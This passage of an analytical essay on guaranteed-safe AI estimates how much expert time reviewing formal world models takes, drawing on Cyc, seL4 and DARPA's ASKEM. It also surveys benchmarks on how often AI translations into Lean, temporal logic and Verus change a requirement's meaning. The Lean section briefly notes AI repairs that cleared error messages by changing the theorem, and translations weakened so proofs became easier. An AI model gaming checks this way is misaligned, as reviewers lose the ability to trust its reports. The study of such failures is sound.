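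| Something nobody mentioned | Ebola transmission from the dead | A route of infection is missing from the model |

Software can already help with several of these by searching for counterexamples, and standard fitting methods can show when many pairs of β and γ are equally plausible. Experts can also write short tests in advance, as contributors to the Liquid Tensor Experiment did for its main definitions. One test confirmed that Ext takes a known nonzero value in a simple case, which ruled out a definition that made everything zero. For the epidemic, an expert could require that doubling a city's population, with the same share infected at the start, leaves the peak infected share unchanged. Equations without the division by N would fail this test.

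The Ebola case is much harder because the model without transmission from the dead contains no vague term or missing condition, and it fits the case counts. To ask whether corpses transmit the disease, the assistant would have to know how families bury their dead and see why that matters. An AI system with the knowledge of a good epidemiologist might do this, and Dalrymple's original limit of roughly human ability would allow such a system. But the assistant would then be helping to choose the model's structure, even if the expert kept the final decision.

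Experts can therefore keep authority over the model's structure without settling it before the AI starts, provided they stay available while it works. How much they see depends on which choices the AI passes on to them. After the Kakeya project, Asher and colleagues suggest that people stop checking routine intermediate steps and concentrate on definitions, main statements and the finished release. In a world model, an assumption about burials could easily look like such a step and go unchecked.

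## How far human time limits the size of such models

An expert who stays available while an AI system works can give it only a limited number of hours. Teams that built large formal models before today's AI recorded how they spent their time. One of the largest projects spent most of its time writing down what people know, and another spent most of its time on proof.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

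In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist such as a doctor by applying a few hundred if-then rules. An engineer had to get each rule from the specialist and write it in the program's language. Researchers called this slow step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, treated it as one of two main obstacles to large intelligent programs. The other was brittleness, meaning programs failed on problems their builders had not foreseen.

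Their remedy for both was Cyc, a huge store of everyday knowledge in formal language. They expected it to be easier to add knowledge to a program that already held a lot, because an engineer could copy a similar entry and edit it. They wanted deciding what knowledge to enter to take longer than entering it, an aim close to that of Dalrymple's programme four decades later. They estimated that entering a desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 short articles would take 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day.

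But deciding and entering were hard to separate. To enter the fact that grebes have small wings, the team had to choose between six meanings. The wings might be short in centimetres, for example, or short compared with the wings of other water birds. In the encyclopedia, the sentence meant that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than other water birds do.

Ten years later, in an article also called *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that about 100 person-years of work had produced a million handwritten rules, and that most of the time had gone into codifying knowledge. At 1,700 working hours a year, this comes to roughly ten minutes per rule. By 2023 the project had used 2,000 person-years and held tens of millions of rules and facts, according to Lenat and Marcus (2023) in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. The team checked each one by hand before entering it.

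General rules saved much of this work. The team would have needed tens of millions of separate statements to record that no moose is a mouse, and so on for each pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. Instead they loaded the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Lenat and Marcus estimate that generalizations like this cut the work from a trillion hours to a few million. When Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, tried larger teams, total output usually fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer.

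Yuxi Liu's critical history, *Cyc*, puts the project's cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that the system ever became generally intelligent. That is a fair verdict on Cyc's ambitions, but a safety team modelling a power grid doesn't need to model everyday knowledge, so the time spent per statement is more relevant. Cyc's engineers spent about ten minutes each on statements as simple as "you have to be awake to eat". Almost none of that time went into proof, since most of the rules were only true by default.

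### Where the seL4 team's time went

The seL4 kernel had the opposite pattern. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, recorded the effort for each part.

| Part | Length | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract specification of what the kernel should do | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Prototype, including design and testing | 5,700 lines | 2 person-years |
| Final program in the language C | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
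| Proof that the program meets the specification | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years, 9 of them on tools and libraries |

The proof took about nine-tenths of the time. It has two stages, and 80% of the effort in the larger one went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation, such as that no two objects in the kernel's memory overlap. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the proof at about 3,500 printed pages and the whole project at about 25 person-years (Ammann's figure is 27).

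The specification took only about seven minutes a line, not far from Cyc's rate, but the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in a more detailed one. About half of these related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. The people doing the proof could not finish until the specification made sense, so they also reviewed it very thoroughly. If AI does the proving, people lose that review unless the AI reports every obstacle it meets.

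Changes took a lot of work when they affected many parts of the kernel at once. One new operation that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof, about a third of the time the team had spent on verification until then. These features needed new invariants, and the team had to show that every operation in the kernel preserved them. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that they kept the proof up to date through almost a decade of such changes. A world model would need the same kind of upkeep, since a city keeps changing.

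### Software that drafts models for experts to edit

*Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling*, from the American defence research agency DARPA, describes a programme (ASKEM) that tried to relieve the bottleneck for scientists. DARPA considered expert modelling slow and prone to mistakes, and complained that modellers lose track of their own assumptions. It chose the research teams in 2022.

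The programme's main tool is a workbench called Terarium, whose features DARPA ASKEM's *Integrated HMI System* lists. In the city, an epidemiologist could use it like this:

1. She uploads several papers about similar diseases. The software extracts their equations, parameter values and policies.
2. AI writes a summary of each model's strengths, limits and biases, and she picks one as a starting point.
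3. She edits the structure, for example by adding people who have caught the disease but can't yet pass it on. She can also split the population by age or district.
4. A checking program looks for impossible predictions and breaches of common-sense rules.
5. The software fits the model to case counts and simulates different policies. It also shows which parameters change the result most.

This is close to the proposed division of labour, except that the expert begins with somebody else's structure. Published papers are a poor record of why a structure has its form. Markakis, Liu and colleagues point out in *Automatically Extracting and Annotating Models From Scientific Publications and Code* (2023) that a paper describes its model only partially and that the code may not exist. They write that governments based major decisions on old, undocumented code early in the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI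 system can recover the equations from such sources, but it may find no trace of the alternatives the modellers rejected.

The best measurements come from ASKE, the smaller programme before ASKEM. DARPA (2021) reported that ASKE's tools made extending an epidemic model 50 times faster and building a new model in another field eight times faster. In one application, the software company Galois helped officials adapt national models to local conditions, so they could judge which best estimated demand for intensive-care beds. Comparable figures for ASKEM do not seem to be public.

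A 50-fold saving leaves the expert very little time to think. *AI and LLM-Assisted Scientific Modeling in Terarium* (Crouch, 2024) reports that extending complex model code takes weeks at best. If it took four weeks, or 160 hours, a 50-fold saving would cut it to about three hours, including all the expert's choices and all the checking. This is plausible for a familiar change to a familiar model. For a new disease, choosing and reviewing might take a fifth of the original time, and then the whole job would be only five times faster even if an AI did everything else instantly.

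HASH, a British software company, leads ARIA's research into how experts and AI agents write and audit formal models together. It is trying the methods out with firms that make and supply chemicals and medicines, according to a company post by its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons (2026). One of its tools, Petrinaut, is an editor for Petri nets, which consist of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. For an epidemic, the places could be susceptible, infected and recovered, and infection would be a transition that takes in one susceptible and one infected person and returns two infected people. An expert can check a diagram of this net without reading equations.

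CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is further along with joining models. The institute released a rough first version in 2024 (*Introducing CatColab*) and still called the software an early alpha in *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025). According to the institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), users can now join models in any of CatColab's modelling languages by marking which variables the models share. One team could draw a model of the epidemic and another a model of the hospitals, and the software would connect them through the number of infected people. This saves rewriting the models, but the teams still have to check that they mean the same thing by "infected".

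### What a person still has to read

AI has changed the division of work most in mathematics. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science, in October 2026 with a machine-checked Lean proof.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, with at most three variables in each condition. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. With n variables, there are 2^n possible choices. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm would need at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles. To refute it, the AI had to show that for every c above zero, however small, some algorithm needs fewer steps than that.

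To trust the result, a mathematician can let Lean check the proof, but she has to read the theorem's statement and the formal definitions of a puzzle, a solution, an algorithm and a step. She needs to read them carefully, because if the definition of a step let a computer search all 2^n choices at once, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless. But there are only a few definitions, and computer scientists have used most of them for decades.

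A safety theorem for the city would have the form "if the city behaves in a way the world model allows, the AI system's advice keeps the chance of overflowing hospitals at or below 1%." The conclusion is short, but the "if" includes the whole world model, so a person has to read every statement in the model. Adding detail to the model of the city therefore gives that person more to read, while lengthening the proof does not.

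The seL4 specification is about a fortieth as long as the proof, so AI proof search can save people a great deal of work. But at 4,900 lines, the specification is still much longer than the statement of a theorem. The kernel is also easier to specify than a city, because its designers could keep it small for the sake of the proof.

A machine can check any fact that can be derived from others already in the model, so nobody has to review it as a separate assumption. The formula for the height of the epidemic, for example, follows from the three equations. The transmission rate and the even mixing of the population can't be derived this way and have to be assumed.

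### Conferences are running short of readers

In theoretical computer science, submissions have risen as papers have come to take less work to write, though they still take as much work to read. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, drew about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 had 1,665.

The programme committee had already tightened the rules because, as it explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each person may submit at most five papers. Every submission is public, carries its authors' names and needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. For 2027, the machine-learning conference ICLR also limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published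 at a major conference in the field.

The figures don't show how many of the extra STOC papers are due to AI. Reviewers also have to decide whether a result is new and worth accepting, as well as check proofs. This makes the comparison with world models closer, because an expert reviewing a model has to judge whether its assumptions are sensible as well as whether the algebra is right. AI can do some of the checking. For its 2026 conference, STOC offered authors an optional AI review of their mathematics, but it did not pass these reviews to the committee.

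### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an expert needs 15 minutes to review one modelling statement, such as an equation, a range for a parameter or a rule about who meets whom. Cyc's engineers and the seL4 team took somewhat less time than this to write a statement, but theirs came with no doubt about whether a stranger had invented it. With 1,700 working hours a year, the totals are:

| Statements in the model | Hours for one reviewer | Person-years with one reviewer each | Person-years with three reviewers each |
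| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 15 | 44 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 147 | 441 |

The column for three reviewers matches the practice at Google that davidad cited as a precedent.

If a reviewer costs £100,000 a year, reviewing a million statements once costs about £15 million, which is less than ARIA is spending on its eight cybersecurity projects. Fifty reviewers could finish in three years. A government could therefore have such a model of its electricity grid if it wanted one.

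A three-year review is too slow for an epidemic. If the city has ten qualified epidemiologists who each work 40 hours a week for two weeks, they have 800 hours in total, enough to review 3,200 statements. During those two weeks, infections in the basic model multiply sixteenfold. More money would not help much, because there are too few other qualified epidemiologists to hire.

Reviewers also need to check how statements interact, as the hospital-bed estimate showed once a policy shifted infections towards older people. A model with 10,000 statements has about 50 million pairs, too many for people to check. If each statement interacts with only five others, there are 25,000 pairs. Reviewing these at 15 minutes each adds 6,250 hours, which raises the full review from 1.5 person-years to about five.

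Maintaining the model also takes expert time. If a tenth of the 10,000 statements change every month, reviewing the changes takes 250 hours a month, which would occupy nearly two full-time experts for as long as the AI system is in use. At the same rate of change, a million statements would occupy more than 170 experts.

These figures depend on the 15 minutes, which is a guess. An expert may approve a familiar equation in one minute and spend a week on a statement about how families react to school closures. The totals would still grow in proportion to the number of statements, and the interactions could grow faster.

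### Reusing what somebody has already reviewed

Large models usually contain many parts of the same type. Suppose a grid has 50,000 parts and each part needs 20 statements, a million in total. If the parts come in 100 types, experts need to review only 2,000 statements, which takes 500 hours, and the software can apply them to every part of the matching type. The experts would still have to check, perhaps by sampling, that the operator's records list the right parts in the right places. This is the best case for reuse, and it is why systems with many well-understood parts suit Dalrymple's proposal.

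The savings come with a new risk, since a mistake in one type would now appear in about 500 places. A component may also be sound in the model it was first used in but wrong in another. To catch this, the next user has to see what the component assumes. *An algebraic framework for structured epidemic modelling* describes how a major health institute compared COVID-19 models in April 2020 using plain-language summaries and simulation results. It proposes software that displays the models' structure directly, so that modellers can see exactly where two models differ.

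Even if every component were perfect, people would still have to review the connections between them. In seL4, the additions that took the most work were those that affected the rest of the kernel. A city has many more such connections than a kernel, and nobody designed it to limit them.

### Reviewing only what affects the result

Most statements in a large model probably have little effect on whether it is safe. In the city, doubling the number of people infected at the start from 100 to 200 raises the peak by only about 50 people, while raising R0 by 1%, from 2 to 2.02, raises it by about 3,500. An expert with only an afternoon to spare should therefore spend it checking R0. If only 5% of 10,000 statements matter this much, reviewing those 500 takes 125 hours.

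A proof can make this selection exact. Suppose each statement in the model rules out some possible behaviour, as in "closing schools raises contact between children and adults by at most 50%". If the proof never uses a statement, the team can delete it without affecting the conclusion, so nobody needs to review it. An AI system could search for proofs that rely on as few assumptions as possible, or on those that experts find easiest to check. Dalrymple's plan to use powerful AI for proof search would then also reduce the time people spend reviewing the model.

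Neither method can select an unstated assumption. For example, the assumption that everyone is equally susceptible has no parameter in the three equations, so an analysis that varies β and γ would never identify it. The ranking also depends on the policy, so it can change once the AI system finds a new policy.

### Using a coarser model

Experts can also leave detail out. To study who can gain access to what, the seL4 team wrote a separate model of the kernel that contains only the details relevant to that question. Klein and colleagues recommend adding such a model whenever analysing a specific property.

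An epidemic model that divides a city into 20 age groups in each of 10 districts has 200 groups and 40,000 rates of transmission between them. Reviewing every rate would take 10,000 hours, nearly six person-years. If the modeller assumes that age groups mix in the same pattern within and between all districts, the model needs only one table of 400 rates for ages and another of 100 for districts, and the review takes 125 hours.

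That assumption is wrong, however, because many adults commute to other districts while most children go to school near home. The modeller has replaced thousands of small questions with one large one, which helps only if somebody checks it. If she allows for the difference by widening the ranges, the model stays short, but the verifier may be unable to certify any useful policy, as happened with the school closures. Coarse models work best where a wide safety margin is easy to provide. Engineers can add extra steel to a bridge, but the city's hospitals have room for only about 7,000 more infections at the peak than the basic model predicts.

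### Opening the work to many contributors

The Gaia Network is a proposal to build the world model roughly the way people built the Web. Anyone could publish a causal model of the part of the world they know best, such as a farm or a factory, and connect it to live data. Models of the same thing could compete, and users would choose whichever predicts best for them. A shared measure of how much a model reduces uncertainty would let people price knowledge and pay for it. Its designers doubt that a scientific collaboration like CERN's could grow a thousandfold without breaking down, and think that only ordinary economic incentives could bring in enough scientists and companies.

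They argue that such a network would converge on the truth, because new observations would eventually correct bad models and users would learn which contributors to trust. They acknowledge that this argument is heuristic and has no direct evidence yet, although they built a prototype in 2023.

The network can draw on local knowledge, such as what a farmer knows about her land, that no panel of experts would think to ask about. It also tests models against new data every day, so errors about everyday matters can't last long. But competition on predictions rewards models for getting common events right, so a model that leaves out a rare disaster may lead the rankings for years. The network is also easier to join because it does not require contributors to formalize their models strictly, but a verifier needs exact statements to prove anything.

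More contributors also mean more to read. The conferences STOC and ICLR have plenty of people willing to contribute, and have begun to limit them. Cyc's managers could choose and train their staff, but still found that larger teams usually got less done. Contributors to a world model can work separately where its parts have few connections and a machine can check that the parts fit together, as many volunteers have done in formal mathematics. Someone still has to judge whether two models that fit together formally also describe the same city.

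## How often AI translation into formal language changes the meaning

Suppose an epidemiologist asks for the city's safety specification from earlier, a probability of at most 1% that the hospitals are ever overwhelmed, and the AI system writes the misleading version, at most 1% on each day. Over 100 days, with I_t for the number of infected people on day t and K for the hospital limit, the two statements are:

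- What she asked for: P(I_t > K for at least one t from 1 to 100) ≤ 0.01
- What the AI wrote: for every t from 1 to 100, P(I_t > K) ≤ 0.01

As the earlier example showed, the AI's version can hold even if the hospitals are certain to be overwhelmed at some point. It would allow a 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% chance of at least one overwhelmed day if the days were independent, but only 1% if the hospitals were overwhelmed either on all 100 days or on none. Infections change fairly slowly from day to day, so the true figure would probably be well below 63%, but a proof of the AI's version does not establish that.

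A certificate for the AI's version would concern the right hospitals and contain the right number, so an official could easily take it for the guarantee the epidemiologist wanted. It is also easier to obtain, because the statement is weaker. (Lowering the daily limit to 0.01% would be enough to repair it, since the chance of at least one overwhelmed day can't exceed the sum of the daily chances.)

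AI systems do make mistakes of this type. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a small test in which ChatGPT had to list the possible readings of five ambiguous requirements. Of ChatGPT's 14 formulas, 11 matched a legitimate reading. The main fault was attaching a condition to the wrong point or period in time.

### Kinds of error

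| Kind of error | Example in the city | Effect on the safety proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantifier in the wrong place | "Ever" becomes "on each day" | Easier |
| Missing condition | The model no longer rules out more infections than there are people | Harder, and perhaps impossible |
| Contradictory conditions | One rule makes immunity permanent and another lets it fade | Trivial |
| Wrong unit or definition | The weekly recovery rate, 1.4, goes into equations that run in days, so R0 falls from 2 to 0.29 | Easier, because the epidemic disappears |
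| Weakened conclusion | "The hospitals never overflow" becomes "the hospitals are not overflowing on day 100" | Easier |

The dangerous translation errors are those that make the proof easier, as in the Kakeya project. The world model provides the assumptions of a safety theorem, so an error makes the proof easier by adding an assumption to the model or leaving out part of the specification.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these errors in AI translations of textbook mathematics into Lean. One theorem was about sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each member. The textbook meant invertible matrices, but the AI left that condition out, and Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition of the translated theorem but contradicts its conclusion.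 In another translation, the formula for a condition on every loop in a region never used the loop, so the condition was always true.

Lean's arithmetic can also change a claim's meaning. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is zero. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports several problems in which this rule had silently altered the claim. For the city, a translator might define free beds as beds minus patients. With 8,000 beds and 9,600 patients, Lean would calculate zero free beds, so the requirement that free beds never fall below zero would hold however many patients arrived.

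### Mathematics into Lean

Zhang and colleagues took 227 university-level statements from four textbooks and asked AI systems to state each one in Lean without proving it. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. To test this method, three people independently scored a random sample of 59 translations from another system, and their majority verdict agreed with the method's on 54.

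Some of the judges' rejections were mistakes, so a further review checked which of the rejected translations contained real errors. Three people reviewed those from GPT-5.2 with tools, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those from the other systems. For the two newest models, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

| Translator | Accepted by Lean | Accepted by Lean and judged faithful | Errors found, as a share of what Lean accepted |
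| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting tool and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.4% |

The improvement is very large. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 translations by the two newest models, but the review found real errors in only four of them. It attributed the other 50 rejections to mistakes by the judge, faults in the textbook statements, or both.

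However, the figures in the last column are minimums, because the review covered only rejected translations. An expert checked 70 translations by the tool-using GPT-5.2 that both judges had accepted, and found 3 wrong. If accepted translations by the newest models were wrong equally often, those models' true error rate would be around 4% or 5%, though better translators probably make fewer errors for the judges to miss. The review also missed about one in six errors in cases that people had already labelled, and Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen the statements in training.

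When GPT-5.2 could keep revising its translations using Lean's error messages, and no other tools, the number of accepted translations rose from 54 to 203. The number that Lean accepted but the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. With error messages available, 83% of translations that took one or two steps were faithful, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements need more steps, which explains some of the difference, but some repairs removed the error message by changing the theorem.

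Meaning can be lost even when the original is formal. In *ITPEval* (2026), AI systems translated statements into Lean from three other proof languages. Lean accepted 322 translations, and an automatic method proved 174 of them (54%) equivalent to a reference version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 62 of its 74 accepted translations proved equivalent, compared with 10 of 29 for GPT-5.5. The method can fail to prove equivalence even when it holds, so the error rate is lower than these figures might suggest.

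### Requirements into temporal logic

Engineers often write safety requirements in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The city's specification would need an extended version because the standard logic has no probabilities, but translating into either version involves the same problem of attaching a condition to the right time.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from software documents and had six AI models translate each one five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand, and about three-quarters were right. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate on a single attempt, at 83%, and GPT-5-mini was the least accurate, at 63%.

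Only 2 of the 137 recorded faults were syntax errors, so a syntax checker would have been little help. The most common fault, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In another 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the requirement was violated.

Short requirements could be harder to translate than long ones. The models were right only 17% of the time on one that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. They typically wrote that the override is permitted if neither condition holds. That leaves open what happens when one does, which is the only case the requirement was meant to restrict. In the city, "schools may open except when the hospitals are over 90% full" could become "if the hospitals are at most 90% full, schools may open." An AI system could satisfy the second version and still open the schools when every hospital bed was taken.

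A larger test gives a similar overall rate. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) used 5,900 sentence-formula pairs and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 68% correct when given only instructions and 69% when also given examples. Success fell as the requirements became longer or had more layers of timing conditions. However, three of the four versions of each sentence were AI paraphrases, and some of these may have changed the meaning before the translation began.

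*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) classifies the errors that GPT-5.2 made. In the simplest group of formulas, 53% of the errors were confusions between operators and 42% concerned scope or nesting, a category that includes confusing "ever" with "each day". The model almost never chose the wrong quantity. In more complicated formulas, the errors were spread across more categories.

These tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did far better than GPT-5.2 on textbook mathematics. The best error rate today is therefore probably lower than a quarter, but no one has measured it, and it may still be above 1%.

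### Program intent into specifications

A programmer's request can be ambiguous before any AI translates it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Either reading is easy to write formally. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately settle which specification is correct, and considers checking specifications the main bottleneck.

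Experts can miss a flaw even when the intention is clear. In another of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but it didn't require the result to contain all the common elements, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

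In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such flaws occur. They gave AI agents 581 programming-contest problems and asked for specifications in Verus, a tool for proving that Rust programs are correct. Each specification had to define which inputs are valid and which outputs are right. They then ran each specification on an average of more than 200 test cases, many of which contestants had designed to break each other's programs. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every test case.

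Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Some of the failed specifications did not compile, which a checker would catch. But at least 191 of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications compiled and failed a test, while about 336 passed, so at least 36% of those that compiled were wrong.

An AI that can do a task may still be unable to state precisely what the task is. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, and found that it had written a correct program for 153 of them.

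*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications that AI had written together with a program and a proof. Verus accepted about half of the 13,716 files. Wang and colleagues could assess 7,081 of these, and checked whether each specification was non-trivial, gave the right answers on test cases, and could be proved equivalent to a reference using Verus. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

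One of the failures was the specification for a program that should return the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to have the same length as the shortest list, but did not require it to be in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

Not every failure was a proven error, because Verus may be unable to prove that two equivalent specifications are equivalent. About 24% of the accepted files had a concrete counterexample or a provably trivial specification, and another 29% or so failed only the comparison with the reference. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which are well behind today's best, so the rates are out of date. A more lasting result is that a higher acceptance rate did not reliably mean better specifications. In one comparison, Verus accepted 24 percentage points more of DeepSeek-Reasoner's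 files than of Llama's, but their specifications did not clearly differ in correctness.

### Worded problems into optimisation models

The city might also ask an AI system to find the cheapest way to share ventilators among its hospitals. The AI has to choose the variables, write down their limits and state what to minimise, and standard software then finds the best solution. Setting up this problem is closer to building a world model than stating a theorem is.

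Published accuracy figures are least informative about meaning for optimization models, because researchers usually score the final number and do not examine the model that produced it. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that a model with the wrong constraints can return the expected value by accident, and *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) describes four such cases. A wrong limit often has no effect on the particular problem being solved. For example, if a translator typed 80,000 hospital beds instead of 8,000, the plan would be the same in a quiet month but disastrous during an epidemic.

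Scoring by the final value still catches many errors that a compiler misses. *NLData2Opt* (2026) had AI write optimisation models and also derive some parameters from data, as it would when modelling an epidemic. The share of optimisation models with exactly the right final value was consistently lower than the share that compiled.

Planning languages are perhaps the closest formal languages to a world model, because they describe which actions are possible and what each action changes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites results for 2024 models translating into one of these languages, PDDL. More than 96% of the translations had correct syntax, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. Today's models would presumably do much better, so these figures mainly show how much the two measures can differ.

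### Errors in the benchmarks

A benchmark can measure faithful translation only if its own reference answers are right, and many are not.

| Benchmark or collection | Who checked it | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| miniF2F, school and competition mathematics in Lean | Lean experts | About 40% of formal statements contained an error |
| IndustryOR, optimisation problems | Optimisation experts, in four passes over a month | Errors in 50% of test problems |
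| OptMATH, optimisation problems | The same experts | Errors in 41% of test problems |
| Reference specifications for VerusEval | Automatic screening followed by review | 36 probable defects in 762 |
| Theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, in Lean | AI systems, with people confirming the findings | Translation mistakes in 11 of 50 |

The miniF2F figure comes from *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), and the two optimisation figures come from *OptiMind* (2025). In *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), 11 experts also found high error rates in optimisation benchmarks. Some problems had contradictory or incomplete descriptions, and some had the wrong answer.

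The last row is the most useful for comparing AI with people. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how people translated 50 research theorems by hand and reviewed the results before any AI checked them, yet 22% were still wrong. In 7 further cases, the audit found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false. The same source reports 511 corrections of meaning in FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements. The 22% isn't directly comparable with the figure of about 1% for the newest AI models, because research theorems are much harder to state than textbook ones. But it clearly shows that errors remain even after careful human translation and review.

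Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. They found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, such as a counterexample or contradictory conditions. These figures don't give an error rate, because some problems appear in several variants, and half the defects came from one benchmark that had declared its problems as axioms, which let a prover cite them instead of proving them.

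They also corrected 20 faulty statements that had been unprovable. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. Faulty statements can therefore make an AI look worse than it is, while weakened ones make it look better.

### Small translators and frontier models

Dalrymple's 2024 plan limited the modelling AI to roughly human ability so that experts could keep up with it. On open-ended translation, a limit like this would probably make the translations less faithful. Zhang and colleagues tested three specialised systems for translating mathematics into Lean and judged only 10% to 14% of their translations faithful, compared with 83% for the newest general models. At least a quarter of the translations Lean accepted from each specialised system were wrong, including about three-fifths of those from Kimina-Autoformalizer.

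Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two best translators in that test, is also the model that chose experiments more efficiently than human experts in *TasteVal*. A team may not be able to find an AI that translates very reliably but is no more capable than its reviewers.

The gap was smaller for temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa found that Llama 3.3 Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model that an organisation can run on its own computers, was right on 69% of first attempts, against 83% for GPT-5.2. Given five attempts, both models produced at least one correct formula for 93% of the requirements, but someone who knows some temporal logic would have to identify a correct one.

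A small translator can do very well if the language is narrow enough. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes one for robots, built from a model with 421 million parameters. In one version, the model answers a fixed list of questions about the instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which place that is. A simple program then inserts the answers into formulas that an expert has prepared, so the model doesn't write the formulas word by word.

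On three benchmarks, Schön and colleagues' translators matched or beat the best language models that can run locally. On the benchmark about a mining vehicle, they made less than a third as many errors as the most accurate language model trained on the same data. The researchers did not compare them with the largest commercial models. The output is always a well-formed formula, but it may be the wrong one, and the translator can't express a requirement that its question list doesn't cover.

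This design suits the division of labour. An epidemiologist and a logician could prepare the pattern "the probability that [quantity] ever exceeds [limit] within [period] is at most [number]" and check it once. The AI would only fill the gaps, so it could not write the "each day" version unless somebody had also listed that pattern. This would work for safety specifications, which tend to take similar forms, but it would be much harder for a whole world model, since nobody can list in advance every kind of relationship experts might want to describe.

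### From textbook theorems to a model of a city

The results for mathematics are encouraging, but they come from material that is unusually easy to translate. Textbook authors try to write statements with exactly one meaning, and Lean's library already contains most of the definitions. Even so, when Zhang's three reviewers scored the same translations, each pair agreed on only 76% to 91% of them. Epidemiologists would probably agree less often about whether a formula captures "people avoid each other when hospitals are full."

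A new world model also has no correct translation to compare the AI's with. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that the usual tests need either a reference formula or a set of correct example histories, and that a new field has neither. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) explains that two formulas may use different names for the same thing, and that a machine can't test whether they agree unless both refer to a common model. In the city, the experts and the AI are still trying to build that model.

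A low error rate per statement may also be too high for a large model. Suppose that 500 statements strongly affect the safety result, as in the earlier example of a model with 10,000 statements. At an error rate of 1%, about five of them would be wrong, and if errors were independent, the chance that all 500 were correct would be 0.7%. That chance would rise to 61% at an error rate of 0.1%, and reaching 99% would require a rate of about one in 50,000. Errors may well cluster, for example if the AI misunderstands one word everywhere it appears. Clustering would make an error-free model more likely at the same average rate, but each misunderstanding would affect many statements.

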